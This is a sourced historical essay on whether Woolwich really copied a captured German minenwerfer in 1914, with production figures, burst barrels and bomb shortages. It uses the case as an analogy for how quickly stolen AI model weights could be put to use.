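# Copying a captured German trench mortar in 1914–1915, and what it suggests about stolen AI model weights

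## Trench mortars, model weights and three kinds of copy

A trench mortar is a light, short-range weapon that throws a bomb steeply into nearby trenches. When the armies in France and Belgium dug in during the autumn of 1914, the German Army had a small stock of them, called minenwerfer ("mine throwers"), and the British Army had none. According to a much-repeated account, the Royal Arsenal at Woolwich, the British government's main works for guns and ammunition, received one captured minenwerfer that November, and 100 copies reached the front by Christmas. The Long, Long Trail's *The British trench mortar batteries in the First World War*, an online history of the units, gives a much lower figure of twelve experimental mortars in December.

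Model weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how an AI model turns input into output. The companies that train the most capable models keep these numbers in files, which a thief could take. The thief, like the British in 1914, would then have a specimen of something the other side had made. If British engineers really made a hundred copies of one captured mortar within weeks, that looks like a hint about how soon a thief could put stolen weights to use. No published work seems to have made this comparison or checked whether it holds.

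### Why armies in trenches wanted mortars

An ordinary field gun of 1914 fired on a nearly flat path, so a man in a deep, narrow trench was fairly safe from it. To reach him, a shell had to come down from above. Howitzers could do that, but they stood kilometres to the rear, and from there they could not reliably hit a single machine-gun post or fire safely at an enemy close to their own infantry. Reibert (2013), in *Die Entwicklung des Granatwerfers im Ersten Weltkrieg*, a German doctoral thesis on the history of the mortar, adds that the guns had to shift their fire to the rear at the moment the attacking infantry left cover, when the infantry most needed help. Artillery shells were also poor at clearing barbed wire, because they did their damage with splinters, which mostly passed between the strands, and clearing a gap took blast.

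Besiegers in the 18th century habitually used small mortars called coehorns in their trenches, but these disappeared when rifled guns changed siege methods, according to Encyclopedia Britannica's *Trench Ordnance*, an article from just after the First World War. Armies needed such a weapon again at Port Arthur, the Russian fortress in Manchuria that the Japanese Army besieged from August 1904 to January 1905. Soldiers there could throw a grenade perhaps 25 metres by hand, so the Japanese built mortars on the spot to reach further. A Norwegian officer who reported the siege for the *Daily Mail*, and whom Reibert quotes, described a wooden tube about 70 centimetres long with a 12-centimetre bore, made of two half-cylinders held together by bamboo hoops. The tube sat on planks at a fixed 45 degrees, and the crew changed the range, from 50 to 200 metres, by changing the amount of powder.

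Roads to the Great War (2021) notes that many foreigners saw this, including British observers. Most European armies attributed it to the peculiar conditions of East Asia. In Reibert's account, Germany was the only great power to follow it up.

### How Germany came to have minenwerfer

The Prussian Engineer Committee, which bought equipment for the army's engineers, wanted a high-angle weapon for attacking fortresses. From 1907 it worked on one with Rheinmetall, an arms firm in Düsseldorf. The weapon had to fit in a trench 1.5 metres wide and 2 metres deep, come apart for carrying, and throw about 50 kilograms of explosive 200 to 300 metres.

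Rheinmetall's chief designer, Carl Völler, first tried a rigid mounting, which proved inadequate, so he added a recoil system. The bomb tumbled in flight when fired from a smooth barrel, so he added rifling, the spiral grooves that spin a projectile and keep it pointing forwards. Rheinmetall first showed the 25-centimetre heavy minenwerfer in 1909, and testing continued until 1911. The army bought six for trials with troops and then ordered 70 more. The 17-centimetre medium type took less time to develop. Rheinmetall began work on it in 1911, based it on the heavy type, and finished design and testing by the end of 1912. It entered service in 1913. A light type had been designed by the time war broke out but had not reached the troops.

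So a capable firm with a patient customer spent about four years on the first weapon, and less than two on a smaller version of a design it already understood.

Sources disagree about how many of these mortars existed in August 1914. The usual total is about 160, which Bulgarian Artillery's *Minenwerfer*, a page on a specialist reference site, breaks down into 44 heavy and 116 medium. Reibert also lists 116 medium but has 70 heavy, for a total of 186. Perhaps the factory had delivered only 44 of 70 heavy mortars ordered, but that is a guess. Either total was tiny for a front hundreds of miles long. The army had bought the mortars for sieges and used them against the forts of Liège, Maubeuge and Antwerp. When the front stopped moving, German troops also had to improvise with sawn-off shell cases and old bronze mortars, according to Encyclopedia Britannica.

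The British were less prepared. *A Muse of Fire* (Saunders, 2008), a thesis on British trench munitions, finds that Britain had effectively no trench mortars at the outbreak of war and no organisation that could quickly design, make and supply them.

They were also confused about which weapon they were facing. Germany kept the Rheinmetall weapons secret. Krupp, the country's largest arms maker, had designed a rival on its own initiative, a small gun that fired a big round bomb on the end of a rod. Hoping for sales, it let magazines describe the gun in detail in 1910 and 1911, but it sold none and built only one, for trials. In January 1915 the *Nelson Evening Mail* of New Zealand, digitised by Papers Past, reprinted a London newspaper's description of the "minenwurfer" then troubling British troops. The article describes a gun with a bore of under 3 inches, a barrel weighing 120 pounds and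 a spherical bomb of nearly 200 pounds. That is a fair description of the Krupp gun, which the German Army had turned down. Details of the weapon the army had adopted were much harder to find, which is a good reason to want a captured one.

### What a minenwerfer was made of

The minenwerfer was a fairly sophisticated, scaled-down siege howitzer. The barrel of the heavy type was only 76 centimetres long, three times its bore, so the nose of a full-size bomb stuck out of the muzzle. Six shallow rifling grooves ran down the inside. Because the crew loaded from the muzzle, the bomb had to fit the grooves before firing, so the makers cut a matching pattern into the driving band, the ring around the bomb that grips the rifling.

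The barrel slid inside a jacket that carried the recoil system, which had one cylinder above and one below. When the mortar fired, the barrel recoiled by up to 25 centimetres and pushed a piston through glycerine. The glycerine could escape only along narrowing grooves, and its resistance absorbed the energy. A spring then pushed the barrel back into place. The jacket hung in a two-sided carriage with handwheels for aiming, and the carriage turned on a pivot fixed to a steel bedplate with spikes that dug into the ground.

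Sources give different weights for the mortars, perhaps because compilers disagree on which fittings to count. The figures below are for the patterns of 1914. Later versions with longer barrels were heavier, and descriptions of the early weapon often give their weights instead. Bulgarian Artillery's *Rheinmetall heavy Minenwerfer* also lists weights by part, with the barrel at 148 kilograms, the carriage at 152 and the platform at 232.

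| Type | Source | Ready to fire | On its wheels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy, 25 cm | Reibert | 570 kg | 730 kg |
| Heavy, 25 cm | Encyclopedia Britannica | 618 kg | – |
| Heavy, 25 cm | Bulgarian Artillery | 660 kg | 955 kg |
| Medium, 17 cm | Reibert | 525 kg | 820 kg |
| Medium, 17 cm | Encyclopedia Britannica | 483 kg | – |

The weapon weighed about half a tonne, which was heavy to drag through mud but very light for the bomb it threw. The full-size heavy bomb weighed about 97 kilograms, roughly half of it explosive. Encyclopedia Britannica compares this with a German 21-centimetre howitzer, whose 83-kilogram shell held 8 kilograms of explosive. The bomb could hold more explosive because it was fired at a lower speed. A howitzer shell needs thick walls to survive a long-range shot, whereas the minenwerfer fired its bomb at about 65 metres per second, to land less than 600 metres away,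 so thin walls were enough.

The fuze, which set off the main charge, sat on top of the bomb and could work either on impact or after a set time. Firing was slow. The crew of seven stood the barrel upright, rammed in the propellant, lowered the bomb in on a three-legged handle, tilted the barrel to the right angle, screwed in the fuze, set its timing, connected an electric igniter and fired from a distance.

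The bomb gave the Germans more trouble than the barrel. Reibert reproduces an ammunition list of March 1918 with ten successive patterns of the full-size heavy bomb, the first six marked as unusable. Over the series the makers switched explosives, strengthened the walls and thickened the base. Some of the cheaper fillings were so sensitive that they caused prematures, bombs that explode in the barrel or just after leaving it. A premature killed Völler in 1916. An engineer who perfectly copied an early bomb would have reproduced a design that the Germans later withdrew.

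### Model weights and inference

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a very long calculation. Software splits the input text into short pieces called tokens and turns each into a list of numbers. The model multiplies those numbers by its weights, adds up the results, applies some other simple steps and repeats this through many layers. With inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −1, one small part of the calculation is 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−1) = −2. The calculation ends with a score for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Running a trained model to get output is called inference.

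Training sets the values of the weights, which start out random. The training software gives the model some text, measures how badly it predicted the next token, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Almost all of the expense of making a model goes into finding good values, and the finished result is just a list of numbers.

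Developers store that list as a file, or a set of files, because a computer's working memory is erased when the power goes off, and losing the weights would mean training the model again. A popular model also has to run on many machines at once, and each needs the same weights. The total size is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta published for anyone to download in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

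Running a model from its weights file also requires a description of the model's architecture (how many layers there are and which numbers go where), the table that converts text into tokens, a program that does the arithmetic in the right order, and computers with enough memory and speed. Developers who publish their weights normally publish the description and the token table too, and other people routinely get these models running. A thief might not find everything stored together.

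A mortar without bombs is as useless as a weight file with nothing to run it on, but the bombs are harder to get. Most trench mortars took ammunition made for that one design, according to Encyclopedia Britannica, so a captor who ran out of German bombs had to make more. Much of what a weight file needs is general-purpose equipment that already exists for running other models.

### Exact copy, reproduction, substitute

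People use "copy" for at least three different things, and the comparison between mortars and weights goes wrong if they run together.

An exact copy is identical to the original. When someone copies a photograph from a phone to a laptop, the new file has the same bits in the same order as the old one. A copy of that copy is just as good, and whoever makes it doesn't need to know what the picture shows.

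A reproduction is a new object built to the original's design after someone has examined a specimen. A locksmith makes one when cutting a spare house key, tracing the old key's outline onto a blank. The new key usually works but sometimes sticks. The job takes a few minutes only because the locksmith already owns the cutting machine and the right blanks.

A substitute is a different design that does the same job. A candle, for example, can replace a light bulb when the power fails, and a candle maker doesn't need to study light bulbs.

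Stolen weights are an exact copy. Given the same software, the thief's file will produce what the developer's file produces, and the developer still has the original. A captured mortar can't be duplicated this way. Its new owners can fire it until the captured bombs run out. They can also measure it, draw it and machine a reproduction, but like a locksmith they have to worry about fit, and they also have the more serious problem of explosives. Or they can take the general idea and build something simpler, which doesn't require a captured mortar. Reibert traces a later British mortar, the 2-inch "toffee apple", to the Krupp gun that the magazines had described before the war.

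Some weapons fall between a reproduction and a substitute. If an engineer keeps the bore of a minenwerfer but leaves out the rifling and the recoil system, a newspaper or a staff officer might well call the result a copy. A claim about "100 copies" may therefore include weapons that were not full reproductions.

The time it took to copy a captured mortar is no guide to how long it takes to copy stolen model weights, because an 810-gigabyte file crosses a one-gigabit-per-second connection in under two hours. But in both cases, having a copy is not enough to use it. The mortar needed safe bombs, working fuzes and trained crews, while the weights need software, computers and people who can run them. The mortar can help us estimate the time between the theft of weights and their use only if the delays at this later stage have similar causes.

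## What Woolwich made, and when

The story of the hundred copies goes back to an article on minenwerfer by Ian Hogg, a former artilleryman and prolific writer on weapons, in issue 37 of the magazine *War Monthly* in 1976. People who repeat the story cite Hogg, and no earlier source has come to light. One statement in a popular magazine, 62 years after the event, is weak evidence for such a feat, even though Hogg knew a great deal about artillery and Woolwich is where one would expect the army to send a captured mortar.

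The story also omits the size of the minenwerfer the British had captured, which matters because a light one would have been much easier to copy than a heavy one. The best guess is a medium one, because Germany started the war with more medium ones than heavy ones, and it is unclear how many light ones had reached Flanders by November.

British press coverage doesn't help identify the captured mortar. On 18 November 1914 the *Illustrated War News* printed a picture of a German trench mortar that threw a 187-pound shell, according to Mary Evans Picture Library's *German trench-mortar WWI*. That is too light for a full-size heavy minenwerfer bomb and far too heavy for a medium one, which weighed about 110 pounds. It fits the Krupp gun better, so the picture, though printed in the month of the supposed capture, probably showed the wrong weapon. The magazine's editor may not have known what Woolwich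 was working on.

### The dated record

Other writers give dates and quantities, and their chronology is quite different. Most of it comes from *British and Australian First World War Mortars* (Andrew, 2016), an article for the Western Front Association. *Trench Mortar Development*, a post on the Great War Forum, adds two steps before the first order. *A System of Change* (Siotto, 2020), a doctoral dissertation on innovation in the British Army, also includes the second of those steps.

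| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 28 September 1914 | Proposal for special trench weapons from the Siege Committee of the War Office, the department that ran the army | *Trench Mortar Development* |
| 20 October | Request for such weapons from British headquarters in France | *Trench Mortar Development*, Siotto |
| 10 November | Order for twelve 4-inch mortars and 500 bombs | Andrew |
| By 31 December | Issue of all twelve | Andrew |
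| 3 January 1915 | Dispatch to France of twenty 3.7-inch mortars and 1,000 bombs | Andrew |
| 8 March | Dispatch of six 1.57-inch mortars and 250 bombs | Andrew |
| 11 March | Dispatch of two 2-inch mortars and 50 bombs | Andrew |
| 1 April | 106 British-built mortars in France | Andrew |

The army had known for years that it might want something of the kind. Andrew mentions a 1906 proposal, prompted by the Russo-Japanese War, for an infantry "bombard" that never entered service. In 1914 the Siege Committee made its proposal 22 days before headquarters in France asked for anything. The order came 21 days after that request.

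Andrew dates the issue only to the end of the year, so the mortars were issued at most 51 days after the order and at most 72 days after the request. According to The Long, Long Trail, twelve mortars arrived in France in December, so the wait after the order could have been as short as three weeks.

That was quick for an arsenal with no modern trench mortar to build on, but the order was for only twelve. If Woolwich was about to produce a hundred copies of a much better weapon in the same few weeks, it is hard to see why anyone would have ordered a dozen improvised ones.

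The chronology rests on fewer independent sources than the table suggests. For the request of 20 October, the forum post *Trench Mortar Development* and Siotto both cite the *History of the Ministry of Munitions*, the official history of the department that took over arms supply in 1915. The post cites pages 33–34 of volume 1, and Siotto cites page 34 of volume 11. Volume 11, part 1 covers trench warfare supplies, so the post's "volume 1" is probably a slip and both sources probably rely on the same page.

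The official historians may also have had a motive to make the War Office's work in 1914 look bad. Saunders argues that the Ministry deliberately underplayed that work and overlooked what the Royal Engineers did in France. But the historians weren't writing for the public. A contributor to the Great War Forum thread *History of the Ministry of Munitions Great Britain* (Skipman, 2015) recalls that the volumes were marked "Confidential" and "For Official Use Only".

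If Saunders is right, Hogg's account is a little more plausible, because Woolwich may have done more in 1914 than the Ministry's historians gave it credit for. But a hundred mortars would be harder to overlook than a committee's good idea, and they should appear in the later counts.

### Counting the mortars

Andrew's figure of 106 mortars for 1 April 1915 leaves out those that troops made in France and some old ones that the French supplied. British factories made 75 mortars in the first three months of the year. If all 75 had reached France by 1 April, the other 31 must have been made before 1915.

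The dispatches add up to 32, almost the same number. Twelve 4-inch mortars went out in 1914, and the twenty 3.7-inch mortars that left on 3 January must have been ready, or nearly ready, by the end of December.

The figure of 31 is a minimum, because the army could have lost some of the earlier mortars by April. If Woolwich had sent a hundred by Christmas, the 75 from the new year would have brought the total to 175, and 69 of them would have had to burst, wear out or go somewhere other than France within about three months. That is conceivable, since early British mortars did burst.

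But the next quarter's figures make it look very unlikely. Britain made 225 mortars from April to June, which brings the total to 331 with the earlier 106. Andrew counts 317 in France on 1 July, only 14 fewer, and also lists twenty 3.7-inch mortars at Gallipoli. Either the army was losing hardly any mortars, or its clerks were counting every mortar sent without subtracting broken ones. In either case, a gap of 69 in the previous quarter would be very odd.

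*Trench Mortar Development* breaks the July total down by type:

| Type | In France, July 1915 |
|---|---|
| 1.57-inch | 127 |
| 3.7-inch | 125 |
| 4-inch | 40 |
| 2-inch | 25 |
| Total | 317 |

The 4-inch was the Woolwich mortar most like a minenwerfer, and nearly eight months after the first order, only forty were in France.

The production rate in the story is also hard to believe. Even if the captured minenwerfer reached Woolwich on 1 November, making a hundred copies in the 54 days before Christmas would have meant nearly two a day, even with no time set aside for taking the specimen apart, drawing it, making the tools and shipping the copies across the Channel. In the first quarter of 1915 the whole country averaged less than one mortar a day, and most of those were probably much simpler weapons. If the specimen was a medium or heavy one, Woolwich would have built the equivalent of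 more than half the German Army's stock of minenwerfer at the start of the war in under eight weeks.

A hundred new mortars should have left some trace in the war diaries, the daily records that army units kept. The Long, Long Trail's *British trench mortars in France at the Battle of Loos and before* draws on a search of the diaries of several corps, divisions and brigades. The earliest mention it reports is from 6 February 1915, when First Army recorded a telegram from the Quartermaster General, the officer in charge of supply. He announced that ten trench mortars, made by the army's own ordnance service on the lines of communication, would be available at the ammunition railhead. Such a telegram would be unlikely if the army had received a hundred mortars six weeks earlier.

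The lack of diary entries before February is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search grew out of questions about units of 1915 and covered only part of the army. The search also found no entry for the twelve mortars of December, although an Imperial War Museum photograph shows a trench mortar demonstration at Armentières on 30 December. If twelve mortars could go unrecorded in those diaries, a larger number might have too, though a hundred would have been much harder to miss.

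### Where the figure of a hundred might come from

None of this explains why a knowledgeable writer would have given the figure of a hundred, and here one can only guess.

Somebody may have counted every mortar at the front, whoever had made it. By the beginning of December the Indian Corps, the troops from British India fighting in France, had made eighteen mortars out of pipe. The French supplied forty old coehorns, which according to Andrew bore the cypher of Louis Philippe, who lost the French throne in 1848. *Trench Mortar Development* dates that transfer to December. Adding the twelve from Woolwich gives a total of 70.

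Other units were also making their own mortars. Philip Neame, a Royal Engineers officer, recalled in a recorded interview cited by Siotto that the 8th Division set up a workshop in a brewery and made dozens of mortars from drainpipes. He was certain that other divisions did the same. Three dozen from the brewery alone would bring the total past a hundred, although we can't tell from Neame's recollection how many were finished by Christmas.

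This is a conjecture, and it can explain the number only if the rest of the story is wrong, because few of these mortars came from Woolwich. The pipe mortars were improvised, and the coehorns were decades old.

The number may also be right and the date wrong. About a hundred British-built mortars were in France by 1 April 1915, and a writer working from notes could easily have attached that figure to the first winter of the war. Or Hogg may have seen a document that nobody has cited since, which we could test only by finding it.

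### Whether the British tried to copy the minenwerfer

Two accounts of what the British did with the German design appear to contradict each other. According to The Long, Long Trail, the British authorities decided against copying it because its ammunition was inherently unsafe. According to Weapons and Warfare, an unsigned article on a military-history website, the army had sent captured German weapons back to England for copying, and some had gone to France.

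The website is the weaker of the two sources. The relevant sentence has no date or source and doesn't make clear whether the weapons that went to France were originals or copies. The same article wrongly credits the minenwerfer to Krupp. The Long, Long Trail doesn't give a source for the decision either, but the reason it gives fits the trouble the Germans had with their own early bombs.

Both accounts could still be true. The army might have sent a minenwerfer home to be copied, and the engineers who examined it might then have advised against copying it. Their refusal is easier to understand if they had a specimen, because it would have been difficult to judge a secret weapon's ammunition unsafe without having seen any. So the first half of Hogg's story, in which a captured minenwerfer reaches Woolwich, may well be correct.

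### The 4-inch mortar

Writers also disagree about which mortar the British built first. The Long, Long Trail describes the twelve mortars of December 1914 as experimental 3.7-inch models with 545 rounds. Andrew and *Trench Mortar Development* describe them as 4-inch, and Andrew gives the number of rounds as 500. 1914-1918-online, a scholarly encyclopedia of the war, likewise reports that the army had only 4-inch mortars in 1914 and that the 3.7-inch came later.

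The 4-inch mortar is the more likely candidate. Andrew gives the date of the order, describes how Woolwich made the weapon, and says the first 3.7-inch mortars sent from Britain left separately in January. Someone condensing the history of that winter could easily have confused the two batches.

Woolwich made the barrel of the 4-inch mortar out of a 6-inch armour-piercing naval shell. This was a sensible shortcut, because such a shell is already thick, tough steel, and boring a 4-inch hole through it leaves walls about an inch thick. Troops all over the front were doing something similar, with less care, when they sawed up old shells. Encyclopedia Britannica judges that no army on either side could provide more than stop-gaps at this stage, which is hard to reconcile with Woolwich having made a hundred minenwerfer.

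To fire the 4-inch, the crew put a propellant charge down the muzzle, lowered the bomb onto it, loaded a blank cartridge into a rifle bolt fixed to the barrel, and pulled the trigger with a cord from behind cover. The steel bomb weighed 3.86 kilograms and flew up to 823 metres. Andrew calls the weapon fairly accurate but slow to load. The shell that served as its barrel was expensive, and the army's workshops had to fix defects in the first model.

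Woolwich's mortar resembled a minenwerfer in its rifling. Both weapons loaded from the muzzle, so their bombs had to be shaped to fit the grooves before loading. The Germans cut a pattern into the driving band, while Woolwich put studs on the bomb.

An engineer might have come up with this after just examining a minenwerfer, or without ever having seen one. British gunners had fired studded shells from rifled muzzle-loading cannon in the 1860s and 1870s. Woolwich had made many of those cannon, and the older men there would have remembered them.

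The resemblance seems to end below the barrel. The Australian War Memorial owns an early example of the light minenwerfer, the type closest in size to the Woolwich mortar. The Memorial's *7.6 cm leichter Minenwerfer 1914 a/A Trench Mortar* describes a short rifled barrel with three recoil cylinders on the outside. The weapon stands on a rectangular baseplate with fittings for wheels, and has a handwheel for elevation and a marked scale for aiming left and right. Andrew describes nothing of the kind on the 4-inch.

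The light minenwerfer fired a bomb of about 4.6 kilograms up to 1,300 metres, so the British 4-inch mortar could do part of its job, but not that of the heavy minenwerfer, whose full-size bomb weighed 25 times as much as the British one.

The twenty mortars that Woolwich sent out in January were simpler still. *Trench Mortar Development* attributes the 3.7-inch to the Indian Corps, and a reader's comment below the post credits a Lieutenant-Colonel Twining of the corps's engineers. That probably explains why Weapons and Warfare calls the January mortar the "Twining" pattern. Roads to the Great War describes the Indian design as a seamless tube two feet long with a plug in the lower end. It stood on a plate or spade, with a two-legged support and an elevating screw. The charge was lit through a hole near the base, and the bombs were made from jam tins.

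Woolwich seems to have copied a trench mortar that winter from its own side, not from the Germans. The Indian Corps had eighteen by the beginning of December, and twenty from Woolwich left for France on 3 January, about a month later. That month is only a rough estimate of how long the copying took, because it is unclear when Woolwich started or whether it worked from a specimen, a drawing or a letter. The design was a pipe on a stand, so it makes sense that it went from the front to the factory so quickly.

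The 2-inch mortar owed more to a German design than any other British mortar did. Andrew and Reibert both trace it to the Krupp gun. The first two 2-inch mortars went to France on 11 March 1915.

### Reproduction or substitute

The 4-inch mortar was a substitute for the minenwerfer. Its makers may have taken the idea of rifling from a captured one, but they built the barrel from a different starting point, gripped the bomb differently and apparently omitted the recoil system, which was the hardest part to make.

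Woolwich very probably did not send a hundred reproductions of a minenwerfer to the front by Christmas 1914. Only Hogg's statement supports that claim, and the order for twelve, the counts for April and July, and the rate of production are all evidence against it. It is much less certain whether Woolwich built one or two reproductions for trials, because mortars that never left the Arsenal wouldn't appear in counts of weapons in France.

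Woolwich's own order books or proof records from November and December 1914 could settle that. The National Archives' *Charts shewing deliveries of trench mortars and ammunition from 1915 to 1917*, held on paper at Kew, might provide a check on the figure of 75, but they begin too late to test the claim about Christmas.

Woolwich therefore took 51 days, from order to issue, to make twelve crude mortars from naval shells. Nobody seems to have recorded how long it would have taken to reproduce a minenwerfer, and quite possibly nobody at Woolwich tried.

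## From a working design to a usable weapon

To copy the minenwerfer, Woolwich would have had to measure and draw the captured one, find steel and spare machines, and bore, rifle and test the barrels. Other people would have had to design a bomb and a fuze, fill the bombs with explosive, ship everything to France and teach soldiers to use it. The mortars the British did build in 1914 and 1915 went through nearly all of these steps, so they show roughly where the time would have gone. Crude barrels took weeks, but bombs in useful numbers took most of a year. The best British mortar of the war first saw action about thirteen months after its inventor had built one.

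### Drawings, steel and machine time

Measuring a captured weapon saves a great deal of inventing, but one specimen doesn't show everything needed to manufacture it. A draughtsman can measure its bore to a fraction of a millimetre, but he can't tell from one barrel how much variation the makers allowed, and a factory needs that figure if every bomb is to fit every barrel. He also can't see how they hardened the steel. He has to guess, and then someone has to test the guesses by building a mortar and firing it.

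British officers who wanted mortars also faced a more basic problem. According to 1914-1918-online's *Science and Technology (Great Britain and Ireland)* (2018), they could not put their needs into engineering terms, so they wrote vague specifications, and they had few established relationships with the designers who received them. A captured minenwerfer ought to have helped, because an officer could show designers what he wanted.

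Steel and machines were in shorter supply than ideas for mortars. According to Encyclopedia Britannica, by the time the armies wanted mortars in quantity, the engineering shops that could do fine ordnance work were fully occupied and took the best metal. Lloyd-Jones and Lewis find in *A War of Machinery* that early in the war the British did not fully recognise the importance of machine tools, such as the lathes and boring machines that cut metal to shape. Until mid-1915 the War Office also planned its orders around what it thought the country could make, according to a StudyLight article on munitions.

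Making the rifled barrel and recoil cylinders of a minenwerfer would have taken up the same kind of machines and the same skilled men needed to make field guns, whereas a mortar that was just a pipe on a stand would not have. The types that followed Woolwich's rifled 4-inch into British service had smooth barrels, so their makers could skip the rifling. Encyclopedia Britannica says that no Allied army used rifled trench mortars, but this overlooks the 4-inch.

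Simple designs also let the army use factories that had never made a gun. The Armourer's Bench's *WW1 2-Inch Trench Mortar* (2019) mentions an initial order for over 800 of the 2-inch type, many of which came from railway workshops. The R.E. Institute's *The Work of the Royal Engineers in the European War, 1914-19* (2018), a scan of an official history from soon after the war, describes firms taking on work quite unlike their peacetime business. Army inspectors had to advise these firms constantly and design special tools and jigs (frames that guide a tool so that every piece comes out alike) for them. Before the war, three men had done all the inspecting for this branch. The history is about engineers' stores such as pumps and railway plant, but a workshop making its first mortar presumably needed at least as much attention.

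### Barrels that burst

The best-known failure is that of the 3.7-inch mortars sent to France in January 1915. According to Weapons and Warfare, eight out of eleven of these "Twining" mortars burst within ten days. Ruffell's *Mortars in World War 1* also says that eight of the first eleven burst, but doesn't mention the ten days, and describes the weapons as crude projectors made from water pipes. Neither gives a source, and the numbers match so exactly that they probably come from the same place. No report, diary or letter from 1915 with these figures has been found.

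The story is also hard to fit with the count of 106 British-built mortars in France on 1 April, which leaves no room for eight losses unless the clerks kept burst mortars on the list. The army also kept acquiring the 3.7-inch and had 125 by July, which would be strange if nearly three-quarters normally burst in ten days. Either somebody had reduced the problem by then, or the first eleven were unlucky, or the army, which was fairly desperate, was willing to take them anyway.

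Woolwich almost certainly only manufactured these mortars, to the Indian Corps's design, although Weapons and Warfare attributes the design to Woolwich. A contributor to the Great War Forum thread *trench mortar to be identified* (battle of loos, 2021) also credits the first ones to Twining, of the corps's sappers and miners. Roads to the Great War's *1915* (2021) names the unit as the 3rd (Bombay) Sappers and Miners.

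Whatever the truth about the eleven, some 3.7-inch barrels did burst, and Andrew gives two causes. One was damp in the barrel, perhaps because wet powder failed to throw out a bomb whose fuze was already burning. The army issued canvas muzzle covers to keep the rain out. The other cause was the fuze, a length of Bickford cord, which has a core of slow-burning powder. If the cord burned too fast, or the flash of the propellant got past it into the filling, the bomb exploded in the barrel. Barrels went on bursting for this reason until the army finished withdrawing the weapon in November 1916.

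The manual for the 3.7-inch mortar required the whole crew to be under cover at the moment of firing because it was "impossible to ensure that there will never be premature" explosions with that type of bomb. On the earliest 3.7-inch mortars, a man lit a fuse with a match or cigarette and ran. Later ones had a rifle bolt and cord like the 4-inch, which was safer for him but did not protect the barrel. According to Encyclopedia Britannica, armies wanted longer-ranged mortars mainly so they could place them far enough behind their own front line that premature explosions would not hit the infantry there.

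A better-documented accident happened on 2 March 1915 at Serny, a village about 35 kilometres behind the front. A single trench mortar explosion killed or wounded about a fifth of V Battery of the Royal Horse Artillery, which had come from India and had not yet fired a shot in the war. The Long, Long Trail's *Trench mortar accident strikes “V” Battery RHA* reconstructs the accident from war diaries and casualty records. Seven men died at once, an officer and six more men died of wounds, and 33 others were wounded. The type of mortar is unclear. So many casualties suggest that a crowd was standing round it, maybe for a lesson or a demonstration.

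### Why proof did not catch the bad bombs

Proof is the test firing that shows a weapon or its ammunition is safe to issue. An inspector can prove a barrel by firing a heavy charge in it and looking for cracks, and a barrel that passes can still be used. Bombs are harder to prove because testing one destroys it, so the inspector has to judge the rest from a sample.

If one bomb in a hundred exploded in the barrel (the true rate in early 1915 is unknown), an inspector who fired 50 would have about a 60 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. He would have to fire about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of catching the fault. Woolwich's first order was for 500 bombs, so that test would have used up most of them. A crew that fired 83 such bombs would more likely than not have one explode in the barrel.

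So scarce bombs were also likely to be badly tested, and some of the testing happened in France. On 7 February 1915, five weeks after Woolwich's twenty 3.7-inch mortars had left, First Army sent headquarters a report on a trial of the type by Captain Drake-Brockman of the Royal Garrison Artillery. The report is in the war diaries, according to The Long, Long Trail.

Inspection was still a worry late in the war, when bombs were plentiful. In November 1917 the Ministry of Munitions prosecuted the managing director of a British firm that supplied mortar bombs to the French government. According to *Defective Bombs* (1917), a report in the New Zealand newspaper the *Dominion*, the allegation was that many of the bombs would have killed the gunners firing them, and that the cause was recklessness, not treachery.

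### Designing and filling a bomb

A mortar bomb is in some ways harder to get right than an artillery shell. Its thin walls and large explosive filling make it more destructive for its weight, but also more dangerous to its own crew when something goes wrong.

The 2-inch mortar had a good reputation but still had faults of this kind. As with the Krupp gun, only the bomb's rod went down the barrel. Andrew writes that when the bomb burst, the rod invariably flew back towards the crew who had fired it and caused casualties among them. In wet weather the bomb tended to fall short. In other weapons that worked the same way, the shock of firing sometimes drove the rod up into the bomb.

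Workers then had to fill the bombs. The artillery needed the same kinds of explosives and propellant, and in 1915 Britain's established method of making cordite, the standard propellant, could not produce enough for the shells it planned. Chemists got round this by finding other solvents. According to 1914-1918-online, the largest advance in filling came from Viscount Chetwynd, a former steelworks manager who knew nothing about explosives. At Chilwell in Nottinghamshire, he adapted machinery for crushing coal, drying sugar and making paint, and ground TNT with porcelain rollers like those used in flour mills. His factory filled 19 million shells during the war, but an explosion there in 1918 killed 134 people.

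### Shipping and crews

The early mortars were a tiny cargo. Five hundred 4-inch bombs weighed under two tonnes, while the South-West India Docks in London alone sent 10,000 tons of engineers' stores to France in January 1915. But a small consignment could still sit on a busy quay if nobody was looking for it. The R.E. Institute describes long delays to engineers' stores at Southampton, which was crowded with troops and too far from London for the War Office to supervise. The engineers moved their shipping to London on 1 January 1915 and put an officer there who followed each load from the factory to the depot in France. It isn't known whether the mortars went by the same route, but they cannot have lost more than a few weeks to delays in port, since twelve reached France within the year.

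Crews were a larger problem, since the British Army of 1914 had no mortar units and nobody to train them. The Long, Long Trail describes infantry, artillery and engineers taking turns at the job as local commanders saw fit. Second Army had a mortar school at Berthen by the spring of 1915. In July the 9th (Scottish) Division set up its own class at Locon for an officer and 20 men, under an artillery officer who had just come from the school at Saint-Venant. Within two weeks the division had planned a series of classes, and it used the pupils to man mortars in a part of the line that had no proper battery.

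A battery of four mortars needed around two officers and 24 men, so there were few people to train and the courses were probably short. But trainees needed mortars to practise with, and 200 of the first 304 Stokes mortars produced at the end of 1915 went to training schools.

### The shortage of bombs

A mortar can fire hundreds of bombs, but the first orders and dispatches included few. The order of 10 November 1914 provided about 42 bombs for each 4-inch mortar. The twenty 3.7-inch mortars left in January with 50 each, and the first two 2-inch mortars left in March with 25 each, enough for a little over eight minutes' firing at three a minute. By the time of the later order for over 800 of the 2-inch mortars, someone had recognised the need for more ammunition, and the order came with 675,000 bombs, or around 840 per mortar.

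Andrew's production figures show how long it took to act on the design. The total for the first period is the number of mortars in France on 1 April.

| Period | Mortars | Bombs | Bombs per mortar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the war to early April 1915 | 106 | 8,816 | 83 |
| April to June | 225 | 42,753 | 190 |
| July to September | 121 | 176,785 | 1,461 |
| October to December | 524 | 182,880 | 349 |

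By the end of March 1915, Britain had made about 83 bombs for each mortar, enough to keep a 2-inch mortar firing for less than half an hour. The Long, Long Trail gives 8,816 bombs as the output of the first quarter of 1915 alone, but adding the few made in 1914 would hardly change this ratio. It calls ammunition "the main bottleneck".

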